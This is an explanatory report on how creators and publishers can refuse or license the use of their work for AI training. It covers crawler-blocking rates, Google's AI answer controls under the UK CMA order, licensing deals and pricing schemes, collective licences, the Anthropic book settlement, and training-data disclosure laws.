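A social platform decides which outside crawlers may take the lighthouse picture, and its terms may also allow it to train on the picture or license it to others. Liu and colleagues found that Adobe and ArtStation promised not to use customers' work for generative AI training or license it for that purpose, while Wix could train its own AI tools on customers' content to maintain and improve its services. An illustrator choosing between hosts would have to read each company's terms and check them again whenever they changed.

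Large platforms have usually included their users by default:

- **Meta** began training on public posts by adults in the EU in May 2025. It notified users and offered an objection form, and it included everyone who didn't object. Users in the United States had no comparable form.
- **LinkedIn** extended its training to members in the EU, the UK and several other places in November 2025. It used a setting that stayed on until a member switched it off.
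- **Substack**, which hosts newsletters, has offered writers a setting that asks AI crawlers not to train on their work. The setting is off by default, and Substack has warned that using it may make a newsletter harder to find in AI search tools.

Each of these companies could have asked its users first. An objection also covers only the account of the person who files it. If a fan publicly reposts the lighthouse picture on Instagram, that copy is covered only if the fan has objected.

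Users can sometimes change a default by protesting. When the art platform DeviantArt launched an image generator in November 2022, it first expected artists to opt out of AI training one by one. After complaints, it reversed the default within days and marked members' work with a "noai" tag. Liu and colleagues found the tag on only 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites in October 2024.

Some platforms have sold access to what their users wrote. Reddit licensed its users' posts to Google and OpenAI in 2024. Stack Exchange, which runs Stack Overflow and other question-and-answer sites, also made a deal with OpenAI that year and stopped blocking OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, in robots.txt. The programmers who wrote the answers didn't get to vote on either decision. When some tried to delete or overwrite their answers in protest, the company restored the text and suspended some of their accounts.

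An illustrator whose platform offers no usable opt-out setting can still leave. Some artists in the San Diego survey had moved from Instagram to Cara, a platform that promises more protection from AI. Others posted less work, or posted it at lower resolution. All of these choices shrink the audience that brings in commissions. Under the European Data Protection Board's test, consent to the use of personal data isn't valid if refusing it causes this kind of detriment, but copyright law sets no such test for a platform's terms.

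### How many sites refuse

Refusal is common among news publishers but rare almost everywhere else. Liu and colleagues used two years of Common Crawl's archives to track 40,455 popular sites. By October 2024, 12% to 14% of the very largest sites had barred at least one AI crawler from their entire site, compared with 8% to 10% of the rest.

The share of reputable news sites that disallowed an AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, according to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025). In a December 2025 count of 100 leading British and American news sites by BuzzStream, a marketing software company, 75% refused CCBot, 62% GPTBot and 46% Google-Extended (cited in Rijo, *Explaining Google-Extended*, 2026).

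The IPTC, the news industry body behind the image label described earlier, tracks which of 63 bots a wider group of about 500 publishers refuses. Its *AI preferences and opt-out signals* reports that 51% refuse none and 24% refuse more than twenty. Publishers that refuse any bots often seem to use a long list, perhaps one that someone else maintains.

Startups, at the other extreme, rarely block training crawlers. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of young companies that sell software and financial services to other businesses, all backed by the investor Y Combinator. They read the crawler rules on 569 sites on 7 October 2026 and found that 82.1% named no AI crawler and only 18 sites, or 3.2%, blocked a training crawler. The researchers sell measurements of how visible companies are in AI answers, so they gain if businesses care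 about visibility. Their result is still easy to believe, since a startup's website is mostly marketing that the company wants people and machines to read.

Publishers also treat bots differently. In the IPTC's count, 38.1% refuse GPTBot, 20.0% refuse OpenAI's search crawler, and only 1.2% refuse Microsoft's Bingbot. Fewer refuse Google-Extended (29.9%) than GPTBot, although Google says Google-Extended has no effect on search rankings. Some publishers may not believe this, or may not want to test it with the company that sends them most of their readers.

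Almost no publishers use the newer signals. The IPTC found a site-wide TDMRep file at nine publishers, Spawning's ai.txt at three, and a link to licence terms in a format called RSL at two. Developers that read only robots.txt would therefore find nearly all the site-wide refusals posted by the publishers the IPTC checked.

Counting robots.txt rules misses sites that block crawlers in other ways. When Liu and colleagues visited 10,000 leading sites in October 2024 under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, 14% blocked the requests at the server. Only 2% of the blocking sites also named those crawlers in robots.txt.

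### Staying in Google's links but out of its answers

Google is harder to refuse than OpenAI or Anthropic, because Googlebot collects pages for both Google's search links and its AI answers. Those answers include AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results, and AI Mode, which works more like a chatbot. Google-Extended doesn't keep a page out of either.

Before June 2026, a site could keep its text out of AI Overviews by using the nosnippet tag, but it then also lost the excerpt under its ordinary search link. Computer Weekly slightly overstated the problem when it reported that month that sites had until then been unable to refuse AI Overviews without leaving ordinary search.

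On 3 June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers withhold pages from its AI answers and from AI training. Under the order, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google must not lower the ordinary search ranking of publishers that do so. The CMA had already given Google "strategic market status" in search, a designation that allows it to set rules for how a powerful company behaves. Most of the order took effect on 3 December 2026, but Google has until early March 2027 to let publishers refuse AI answers page by page.

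Google began testing a control that month. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live*, reports that it reached all sites worldwide by 31 August. Site owners find it in Search Console, Google's free dashboard. Google's *Search generative AI control* says that every site is included unless its owner opts out, and that a change generally takes a few days. Owners can also set the control separately for one section of a site.

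A publisher that wants to refuse Google now has several settings to choose from:

| Setting | What it refuses | What remains in ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| Google-Extended | Gemini training, and grounding in the Gemini app | The full listing |
| Search generative AI control | Links and grounding in AI Overviews and AI Mode | The full listing |
| nosnippet | Use of the page's text in AI Overviews and AI Mode | The link without an excerpt |
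| noindex | Any appearance in Google Search | Nothing |

To refuse both training and AI answers, the newspaper needs the first two settings, one in robots.txt and the other in Search Console. The illustrator may be able to use the Search Console setting for a portfolio, because Search Console accepts subdomains and sections of a site. Only the social platform can decide whether to opt out work posted there.

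The order has gaps. Google can't get round a refusal by paying another company to crawl the site, but it can still use open datasets that anyone can download, so the bridge article could reach Google through Common Crawl. The order also covers only answers shown to people in the UK. Publishers elsewhere have the control because Google chose to release it worldwide, and the order wouldn't stop Google from withdrawing it there.

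### Whether search and AI can be separated

Google told the CMA that Search is an integrated product and that AI Overviews and AI Mode increasingly work as one experience. It opposed letting publishers refuse fine-tuning of the models behind its search answers. It argued that these models, which it also uses for tasks such as ranking, might assess a publisher's pages less accurately if they weren't fine-tuned on them. Google also objected to separate choices on training and grounding for Gemini. Separate choices would let publishers get traffic from AI answers while refusing to let their content train the models that generate those answers.

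Google later made concessions that weaken its case. It told the CMA that it could exclude pages whose publishers had opted out from future fine-tuning of the models it uses only for AI answers, and could build page-level controls within nine months. The worldwide control already lets a site keep its search links while opting out of AI answers. Microsoft also plans separate settings for training and grounding.

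Google has a stronger case about what happens before an answer appears. Googlebot needs to fetch a page only once for both search and AI answers, and even after a page is withdrawn from AI answers, Google may still use it to help its search systems understand language. Many publishers wanted Google to run separate crawlers so they could see each use in their logs and block one without the other. The CMA considered this about as effective as better controls but more expensive, because a second crawl of the whole web would burden Google and millions of sites. It added that either approach would require someone to monitor how Google used the pages internally.

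The CMA also decided against separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode, so publishers must accept or refuse both. Publishers had argued that they might need to appear in the prominent summaries but not in the chatbot. The CMA worried that too many settings would make the choice harder to understand.

### What a refusal costs in visitors

The most widely cited figures on AI summaries come from the Pew Research Center, which recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026), which proposes a new way to set terms for crawlers, reports Pew's results from 68,879 Google searches. Users clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15% when none did. They clicked a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session in 26% of visits with a summary, compared with 16% of those without.

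Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference. Google doesn't show them at random, and they may appear more often for simple factual questions, which people could answer from an ordinary excerpt without clicking. Pew also didn't record which results pages had summaries. It reran the searches later to check for them, so it must have misclassified some searches. If those mistakes were random, they would have made the gap look smaller than it was. The figures also predate the changes Google made to Search in 2026.

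Even if summaries caused the whole drop, the newspaper couldn't undo it by opting out. Suppose 1,000 people search for news about the bridge and Google shows a summary each time. At Pew's rates, about 80 click an ordinary result and 10 click a source cited in the summary. If the newspaper opts out, Google can still write a summary from other sites, perhaps including the aggregator's copy of the article. Ordinary clicks would stay near 80 instead of rising to 150, and the newspaper would lose its share of the 10 clicks on cited sources. It might do better with a story that no other site has covered, because Google might then have nothing to summarise.

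On these numbers, one newspaper neither gains nor loses many clicks by refusing. The summaries would become noticeably worse only if many publishers refused together, and each has a reason to wait for the others to refuse first.

Refusing can have less visible consequences. Top Stories, Google's selection of news articles, has begun to appear inside AI Overviews (Southern, 2026, *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*). A newspaper that leaves the AI features may lose that placement too. Publishers have also had to decide without good data, because Google didn't provide the click figures needed to judge the control when it first appeared (Southern, 2026, *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out*). Since 3 December, Google has had to report clicks from AI Overviews for users in the UK (Dobler, 2026, *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen*).

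*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) estimates how much traffic publishers lost by refusing AI crawlers in robots.txt. It compares the change in traffic at large news sites after a refusal with the change over the same weeks at sites that had not yet refused or never did. By this comparison, weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks. A separate panel that recorded only human browsing also showed a fall, but it was small and imprecisely estimated.

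The size of this drop is hard to explain. The data end before Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, and chatbots sent news sites very few readers during the period covered. Zhao and Berman suggest that refusing made publishers less visible in chatbots' answers, so fewer people thought of visiting them directly. Six weeks seems a short time for that to happen, especially since models trained before the refusal had already learned from the articles. Rijo also cites a BuzzStream finding that 92.3% of top news sites that blocked Google-Extended still appeared as sources in AI answers. Publishers may also have tended to refuse when their traffic was about to fall anyway, and this kind of comparison can't fully rule that out. The result gives publishers a reason to watch their traffic after refusing, but it is weak evidence that a newspaper today would lose 7%.

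The amount of traffic a newspaper risks by refusing crawlers also depends on which company it refuses. Cloudflare compares how many pages each company's crawlers request with how many visitors the company sends back. In mid-2026, according to Chowdhury, Google requested about five pages for each visitor it sent, Perplexity about 190, OpenAI several hundred, and Anthropic somewhat under 2,000. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers, and its ratios may be too high for AI companies because visits from their mobile apps often don't show where the reader came from. Still, the gap is so wide that a newspaper probably risks little traffic by refusing Anthropic and a great deal by refusing Googlebot.

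Publishers' reliance on Google for readers also limits how much the new control can help them. Some publishers told the CMA that they would feel unable to opt out of AI Overviews because the feature is now so prominent. The CMA expects the control to strengthen publishers when they negotiate with Google, and says it may take further steps on fair payment if that doesn't happen. The European Commission has opened its own investigation into whether Google's use of online content for AI is anticompetitive.

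## Licences: who is asked and who is paid

A licence is permission to use a work on agreed terms. A newspaper might let one developer train on its archive for five years in return for an annual fee, and refuse everyone else. A developer that wants a licence needs explicit agreement from someone who could have refused, so it can't treat silence as consent.

The person or company asked for a licence often isn't the creator. A newspaper can decide for its reporters, and a social platform may be able to decide for the illustrators who post there. Book authors usually keep their copyright but give a publisher the exclusive right to publish, in contracts that mostly predate generative AI and don't mention training. Regina Brooks, president of the Association of American Literary Agents, told Publishers Weekly (2025) that authors keep any rights they haven't specifically granted. Only some publishers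 have acted on that view.

### What developers have bought

These six deals give an idea of the market:

| Deal | Content | Reported price | Length | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | News, including The Wall Street Journal | Over $250 million in total | Five years | Training and grounding |
| The New York Times and Amazon, 2025 | News, recipes and sport | $20–25 million a year | Several years | Training and grounding |
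| Agence France-Presse and Mistral, 2025 | News agency stories | Undisclosed | Several years | Grounding |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft, 2024 | Selected older nonfiction books | $5,000 per book | Three years | Training |
| Shutterstock and OpenAI, 2023 | Images, video and music | Undisclosed | Six years | Training |
| Warner Music and Suno, 2025 | Recordings and songs | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Training of music generators |

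Companies rarely publish these contracts, so most of the sums come from press reports. News Corp's figure also includes credits for using OpenAI's products.

A time limit on a licence restricts grounding more effectively than training. When the Agence France-Presse deal ends, Mistral can disconnect its chatbot from the agency's stories, but a model that has trained on a book keeps whatever it learned. Publishers Weekly (2024) reported that Robert Gottlieb, chairman of the literary agency Trident Media Group, raised this problem about the HarperCollins deal because nobody had explained what would happen after the three years.

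Some licences came only after unlicensed training and a lawsuit. Warner Music sued Suno, which generates songs from written prompts, before the two made a deal. The New Publishing Standard reports that Suno agreed to phase out its unlicensed models and replace them with licensed ones. Other rightsholders license their work to one developer while suing another. The New York Times, for example, has licensed its work to Amazon and is suing OpenAI.

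Academic publishers have earned some of the steadiest income from AI licensing. Wiley made $49 million from it in its 2026 fiscal year, according to a Publishers Weekly article quoted in Slashdot's *Are Book Publishers Warming Up to the AI Industry?* (2026).

### Whether anyone asked the creators

HarperCollins asked its authors individually, and each could add a book to the deal by signing a contract addendum. The publisher split the $5,000 evenly with each author who agreed. The developer promised to limit word-for-word reproduction and not to train on pirated material. Mary Rasenberger, chief executive of the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, welcomed the arrangement because HarperCollins, by asking, acknowledged that the right to license a book for training belonged to its author. She was less sure about giving the publisher half the money.

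Many of the authors were uneasy. HarperCollins would not name the buyer, although Bloomberg reported that it was Microsoft, and Gottlieb thought it hard to put an offer to an author without knowing who was making it. Daniel Kibblesmith, who wrote the picture book *Santa's Husband*, posted the offer online with the comment "Abominable". He lost only the $2,500 by refusing, so his choice was about as free as this kind of choice can be. Authors who accepted without knowing who the buyer was understood less about what they were authorising.

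In August 2025, Bloomsbury invited authors of academic and professional books to opt in even before it had finalised a deal with any developer (Hershberger, 2025, *Bloomsbury Explores AI Licensing*). It offered a 20% royalty. If that were a share of the whole fee, a $5,000 licence would bring the author $1,000, compared with $2,500 at HarperCollins. An author who opts in at this stage agrees to deals before the buyers and prices are known.

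Wiley confirmed in 2024 that its authors had no way to opt out of its AI licensing deals. Many Taylor & Francis authors learned from the news that their publisher had sold Microsoft access to its content. Academic authors often sign over their copyright in exchange for publication, so the publisher may not have needed their permission. But they signed before anyone was buying text to train chatbots.

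Reporters have usually had no say in their employers' AI deals. Unions at Vox Media and The Atlantic complained in May 2024 that their employers had signed with OpenAI without consulting them. The French newspaper Le Monde gives its journalists a quarter of its revenue from AI deals, which is generous by the industry's standards, but they still can't keep an article out of those deals.

In music, an artist's opt-in may not cover training. The New Publishing Standard reports that Warner's artists must opt in before Suno's users can work with their name, image, likeness or voice. It does not list training on their recordings, which the label usually owns. A singer could therefore refuse to let anyone imitate their voice while Suno trains on their albums. Individual permission for training is possible in music too. Kobalt, which manages songwriters' rights, let its clients choose whether to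 join its 2025 deal with the audio company ElevenLabs.

Performers' and musicians' organisations from across the Nordic countries formed a common front in June 2026. They objected that record companies were making AI deals behind closed doors without the performers, and demanded collective agreements on AI (Sanganee, 2026, *Nordisk kunstnerfront*). A session musician has little bargaining power alone and more in a union that negotiates for everyone in the studio.

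Shutterstock includes its contributors' pictures in training datasets unless they opt out, and pays them from a fund. As with the AudioSparx opt-out, it is unclear whether contributors who don't respond have consented. Companies can't justify not asking by claiming that every creator would refuse. Publishers Weekly reports that many of the 13,574 British authors who answered a survey by the society that collects their secondary royalties were open to training on their work, provided that developers asked them, paid fairly and gave credit.

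### Prices that a crawler can read

HarperCollins could negotiate because it had thousands of books to offer and an interested buyer. Most websites have neither that much material nor a buyer. Two recent systems are meant to let any site state a price that software can read.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) adds licence terms to robots.txt. It works as follows:

1. The newspaper writes a licence file in XML, a format for structured data. The file lists permitted uses, such as search or AI training, and what each costs. A use can be free, require credit, or carry a fee, for example for each page fetched or each time an answer draws on the page.
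2. It adds a line to robots.txt that gives the file's address, such as `License: https://newspaper.example/license.xml`.
3. A crawler that supports RSL reads the terms, obtains a licence from a licensing server and receives a digital token.
4. The crawler shows the token when it asks for a page.

The licence file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it. The newspaper's server, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles requests to it, has to turn away crawlers without a token. Keller lists Cloudflare and other large content delivery networks among RSL's supporters and says the initiative is driven mostly by American publishers. An associated body, the RSL Collective, offers to negotiate for many sites at once. Version 1.0 of RSL came out in November 2025, but almost none of the publishers in the IPTC's count use it.

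Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl builds the refusal in. A site chooses whether to allow, block or charge each crawler that Cloudflare can identify. If the newspaper decides to charge GPTBot, the exchange would go like this:

1. GPTBot asks for the bridge article.
2. Cloudflare answers with the error code 402, "Payment Required", and a price.
3. GPTBot asks again, this time stating that it accepts the price. It could also have named the most it would pay in its first request.
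4. Cloudflare sends the article and records the charge.
5. Cloudflare later bills the crawler's operator and pays the newspaper.

Under Cloudflare's charging system, a crawler that doesn't pay gets an error instead of the article, so the charge works as a block. Operators have to register with Cloudflare and sign their crawlers' requests, which prevents an impostor from charging its requests to another company, such as OpenAI. A scraper disguised as a reader's browser avoids the charge because Cloudflare doesn't recognise it as a crawler.

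Chowdhury proposes a similar system that any server could run without a company like Cloudflare. A sample file in the proposal sets an illustrative price of $0.002 per request for training. At that price, a developer could fetch an archive of 100,000 articles once for $200 and train every later model on its copy. A publisher would need 10 billion paid requests to earn the $20 million that Amazon reportedly pays The New York Times each year. The newspaper could charge more, but the developer might then take the aggregator's copies for free.

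Cloudflare has concluded that the number of fetches is a poor measure of value. In July 2026 it began turning the scheme into Pay Per Use, which pays a publisher when its content appears in an answer. This suits grounding, where the product can record which pages it retrieved. Training is harder to price this way because there is no record of which of a model's billions of training documents contributed to an answer.

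Chowdhury reports that Pay Per Crawl was still in private beta in September 2026, more than a year after its launch. Cloudflare described Pay Per Use as an experiment with two partners, Ceramic.ai and the search company You.com. None of the largest developers appears to have announced that it buys training data through either Cloudflare scheme or RSL. They have little reason to pay while so many sites let their crawlers in for free.

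Microsoft has set up a marketplace where publishers list content with terms and prices. Developers browse the listings and license material to train models or to use as a source for AI answers, The New Publishing Standard reports.

Crawler fees also go to whoever runs the site. If the wallpaper site joined Pay Per Crawl, it could collect money for the photographer's picture, and a developer might mistake its receipt for permission. The illustrator would earn nothing from crawler visits to the social platform unless the platform chose to share the fees. Chowdhury acknowledges that a signed receipt proves only that a server delivered a page on stated terms, and that contracts still have to cover how the page is later used in a model.

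### Licences from copyright societies

A café can't negotiate with every songwriter whose work it plays, so songwriters have long let collecting societies license their songs together and share out the money. Such a society could sell an AI developer one licence for a whole national repertoire, and some now offer to. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* gives three examples. In September 2025, the Swedish music society STIM launched what it called the world's first collective AI licence for music. The Copyright Clearance Center has introduced a collective AI licence in the United States, and Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency has announced one for generative AI training.

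Few developers have bought these licences. STIM's first customer was a start-up called Songfox, not one of the large AI companies. Governments answering an EU questionnaire in 2025 indicated that such licences "remain rare", and most respondents said that developers were reluctant even to negotiate, according to a summary by the Council of the EU. NOPA (2026), a Norwegian composers' association, told the European Commission in June that developers used its members' works without licences, transparency or compensation.

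EU law partly explains the reluctance. If a song's owner hasn't reserved the rights, the exception for text and data mining may already let a developer train on it for free. STIM and its Nordic counterparts maintain that developing any commercial AI model requires a licence. In *Licensing works for AI* (2026), Viveca Still, a Finnish government lawyer, disagrees at least in part. She considers it obvious that nobody needs permission for a use that an exception clearly covers, and asks whether Nordic societies comply with EU rules when they sell licences for such uses. So a society that wants to sell training licences needs its members' rights reserved first. The Danish music society Koda and the Danish publishers' association have advised their members to reserve their rights, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

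It is less settled whether the society may also decide for its members. The five Nordic music societies are owned by their members, who number close to 250,000 songwriters, composers, lyricists and music publishers, according to TONO, the Norwegian society. Members can vote on policy, which Reddit's users could not do. But a vote also binds members who voted against the policy, and composers who joined in 1995 so that radio stations would pay them were not thinking of AI. The French society Sacem reserved the rights in its whole repertoire in 2023, while Koda left that step to each member. Some respondents in the Council's summary didn't know who held the mandate to opt out.

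Extended collective licensing goes further, because it includes authors who never joined a collecting society. *ECL as a solution for training of AI* (2024), a seminar presentation at Queen Mary University of London, describes the Nordic model. A society negotiates freely with a user, such as a broadcaster. If the society is representative of its field, the law extends the agreement to non-members. EU law requires that non-members can exclude their works easily and at any time.

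Denmark approved its first extended licence for text and data mining and AI tools on 8 December 2025. If a similar licence covered Danish illustration, it would include illustrators who didn't belong to the collecting society and hadn't agreed to be included. They could claim a share of the money, but would have to object to get out. The licence would therefore be an opt-out and not permission from those illustrators. It would still improve on a robots.txt rule alone, because the society has to account for the money and one notice to it could cover every copy that licensees use.

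The presentation lists low opt-out rates as a characteristic of the Nordic model. These rates could mean that authors trust the societies, which have a long record there, or that authors don't know a licence includes them. A Danish expert group, in a report published by the Danish Ministry of Culture, recommends that the EU require explicit consent for text and data mining. It also recommends better conditions for collective licensing. The two recommendations are compatible if the societies license only their own members' works. An extended licence would bring back the opt-out that the consent requirement is meant to remove.

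### The Anthropic book settlement

The largest payment to authors so far came from a legal settlement, not a licence. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. A court ruled in 2025 that training could be fair use but keeping the pirated copies was not, and Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026.

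The settlement covers 482,460 works, far fewer than Anthropic downloaded. A book had to have a standard identifying number and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office, Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains. Rightsholders claimed 440,490 of them, or 91.3%. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces the novelist Courtney Milan's calculation of what each is worth:

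| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500.0 million |
| Lawyers' fees | $101.6 million |
| Expenses, administration and awards to three named authors | $20.9 million |
| Left for rightsholders | $1,377.5 million |
| Per claimed work | About $3,127 |

The first instalment, $2,203.56 per work, went out for undisputed claims in the week of 23 November 2026. The rest is to follow Anthropic's final payment, due within 30 days of its stock market listing that month.

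Publishers share the money because copyright law treats a publisher with an exclusive licence as the legal owner of the right to publish, and an author who earns royalties as its "beneficial" owner. The default split for trade and university press books is half each, so the author of one such book would get about $1,560, and two co-authors about $780 each. Authors who have regained their rights keep the full payment. Bloomsbury told investors that 14,087 of its titles were on the list, and Writer Beware estimates that the publisher will receive about $21 million for them. Many authors resented this. Some pointed out that publishers hadn't written the books, and others that they had lost their payment altogether because a publisher had failed to register the copyright.

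Macmillan offered to compensate its authors for that failure. In September the Authors Guild (2026) asked other publishers to do the same and to give up their claims on books long out of print.

The Anthropic settlement compensates authors for piracy, and its terms suggest that it isn't a belated licence. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), rightsholders gave up only claims about Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the works up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over what Anthropic's models produce or anything the company does later. Anthropic has to destroy the pirated files, whereas a licensee would normally get to use them. The company also stated that neither library was in the training data of any model it has released commercially. The judge had certified the class for the piracy claim alone.

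No one asked the authors beforehand, either. By the time the letters arrived, Anthropic had held the books for years, and it was too late to refuse. An author who cashes the cheque accepts compensation for a past wrong, which doesn't mean the author consented to it.

The settlement also used an opt-out. Class members who did not opt out by 29 January 2026 gave up their claims, whether or not they later applied for the money. About 42,000 works went unclaimed. Unless they had opted out, the owners of those works received nothing and lost the right to sue over the downloads. A group of 100 authors and publishers opted out and have filed their own lawsuits.

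However, the process undercuts a common excuse for not asking, that rightsholders are too difficult or expensive to reach. The administrator sent letters and emails to nearly 595,000 people and companies, and reached rightsholders for 99.5% of the listed works. The reserve for running the process was $18.2 million, about $38 per work. A developer could plausibly have asked first for registered books, which are easier to trace than a picture on a wallpaper site because they come with names, publishers and official records.

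In the United States, developers now have a cheaper lawful alternative to licensing. The same 2025 ruling accepted Anthropic's practice of buying print books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages. An author earns an ordinary royalty on a new copy and nothing on a second-hand one. Publishers Weekly reports that Ingram, a large American book distributor, lets publishers opt out of selling to AI companies that scan books. This works roughly like a robots.txt rule and has the same weaknesses, since the publisher makes the choice and a developer can buy the book elsewhere.

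### Whose market it is

Supporters of licensing can point to a market that hardly existed in 2022. The Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for rightsholders, keeps a list of AI licences that it updated in October 2026, and its *AI Licensing* (2025) calls the market "robust and expanding". Although the list also helps rightsholders argue in court that unlicensed training costs them fees, developers have paid for news, novels, songs and photographs. HarperCollins showed that a big publisher can ask authors individually and still complete a deal. Rasenberger's stated aim is for licensing to replace fair use as the normal basis for AI training.

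Open Future, a European think tank, accepts that a licensing market exists and argues that it can't reach most of the content that models train on. Its *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) observes that deals happen between the largest developers and the largest rightsholders. News Corp can sign one contract worth an average of $50 million a year, but OpenAI would spend more on lawyers to license one illustrator's picture than the picture is worth. Platforms that sell training rights for individual authors, such as Created by Humans, might lower that cost, though they would have to attract a great many authors before a large developer took much interest.

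High prices also shut out smaller developers. A university or a nonprofit such as the Allen Institute for AI can't spend $50 million a year on one news company. If licences became compulsory, OpenAI and Google would pay, but some of their competitors would stop developing models. Keller similarly argues that RSL and pay-per-crawl favour buyers and sellers that can manage payments and contracts. A librarian who wants to archive local news, or a student with a small research crawler, may face the same price as a company worth hundreds of billions.

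Large rightsholders don't necessarily pass licence fees on to creators. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes an October 2026 paper on this by Elena Izyumenko, who teaches intellectual property law at the university. The European Parliament had called unlicensed training a violation of creators' fundamental rights. Izyumenko replies that the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects authors' interests, and that paying a record label doesn't satisfy an author's right merely because the label owns the copyright. She also examines levies and guaranteed payments for creators, and finds weaknesses in each.

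Her argument is about money, but it also applies to permission. A law requiring a licence for all training would give News Corp and Warner Music a veto, but staff reporters and session musicians would have one only if their contracts included it or their unions negotiated it.

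## Checking compliance and changing one's mind

A right to refuse is of little use to someone who can't find out whether a developer respected it. Suppose the newspaper has refused AI training since the day it published the bridge article, and a new chatbot gives detailed answers about the bridge. Those answers don't prove that the developer used the article, since other papers covered the closure too. The newspaper can check its server logs, read what the developer has disclosed about its data, or test the model.

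### What a server log can show

The newspaper's server log records every request, so the newspaper can use it to show that the real GPTBot fetched the bridge article against a rule. But the log doesn't record whether OpenAI then trained on the article or filtered it out, as happens to most crawled pages.

The log also can't show whether Google follows a Google-Extended rule, because that rule covers how Google uses pages, not whether it crawls them. Even if the log records no visits from a developer's crawler, the developer may have got the article another way. The illustrator and the photographer have no access to the logs of the platform and the wallpaper site.

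### What developers have to disclose

Under the EU's AI Act, developers have had to publish a summary of the training content of new models since August 2025. Models already on the market have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) treats each kind of source differently:

| Source | What the developer must publish | What it may leave out |
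|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, and a general description of the rest | Names of the smaller ones |
| Licensed datasets | Whether it has any, and whether they hold text, images, audio or video | Who licensed them |
| Other private datasets | Names that are already publicly known, and a general description of the rest | All other names |
| Its own crawling | Crawler names, dates, behaviour, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains |

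A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type that the developer used. Developers report the total amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, the middle of which covers 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They also describe how they followed rights reservations. They don't have to list individual works or say how much each source contributed.

The newspaper could therefore learn that a developer used Common Crawl, and perhaps that the developer crawled the newspaper's domain, but not that it used the bridge article. For domains missing from the list, the Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped the site for training. The EU's AI Office checks whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but won't investigate whether it used a particular work.

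Developers were slow to comply. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5 days after the duty took effect and described its training data only briefly. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four from smaller developers, and a document about Microsoft's Phi-4 model that resembled the template. Asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

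Blankvoort and Pandit's group, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that it believes need one but don't have it. It grades summaries from A+ to F for transparency and usefulness. Pleias, a small French developer, gets A+ for both. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gets C and D+. AIAL also grades optional fields, so a developer can lose points without breaking a rule.

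But some of the gaps are in fields that developers have to fill in. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that in August no developer had listed the websites it crawled, and that some, including Mistral, hadn't named their crawlers. Most developers that used Common Crawl didn't say which archives they used. Common Crawl's index is public, so if developers named the archives, the newspaper could check whether the bridge article was in them.

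California has its own disclosure law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022 to address 12 topics on their websites. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), these include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain copyrighted material, and when the developer collected them. But the law requires only a high-level summary, and PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and general. AB 2013 also sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its unfair competition law.

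xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law in December 2025. A federal judge refused to suspend it in March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. The appeal court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force in the meantime.

### Why developers disclose so little

xAI argues that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", in the words of the complaint quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It adds that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. There is something to this. Choosing sources and filters is a large part of building a model, and a rival that knew the exact recipe could skip many experiments.

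California replies that it wants only general descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. The trial judge similarly criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). CAIDP, a group that supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that xAI is treating other people's data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. That is a strong objection to hiding where the data came from, but a weaker one to hiding the proportions and filters, which are the developer's own work and which the photographer doesn't need to know.

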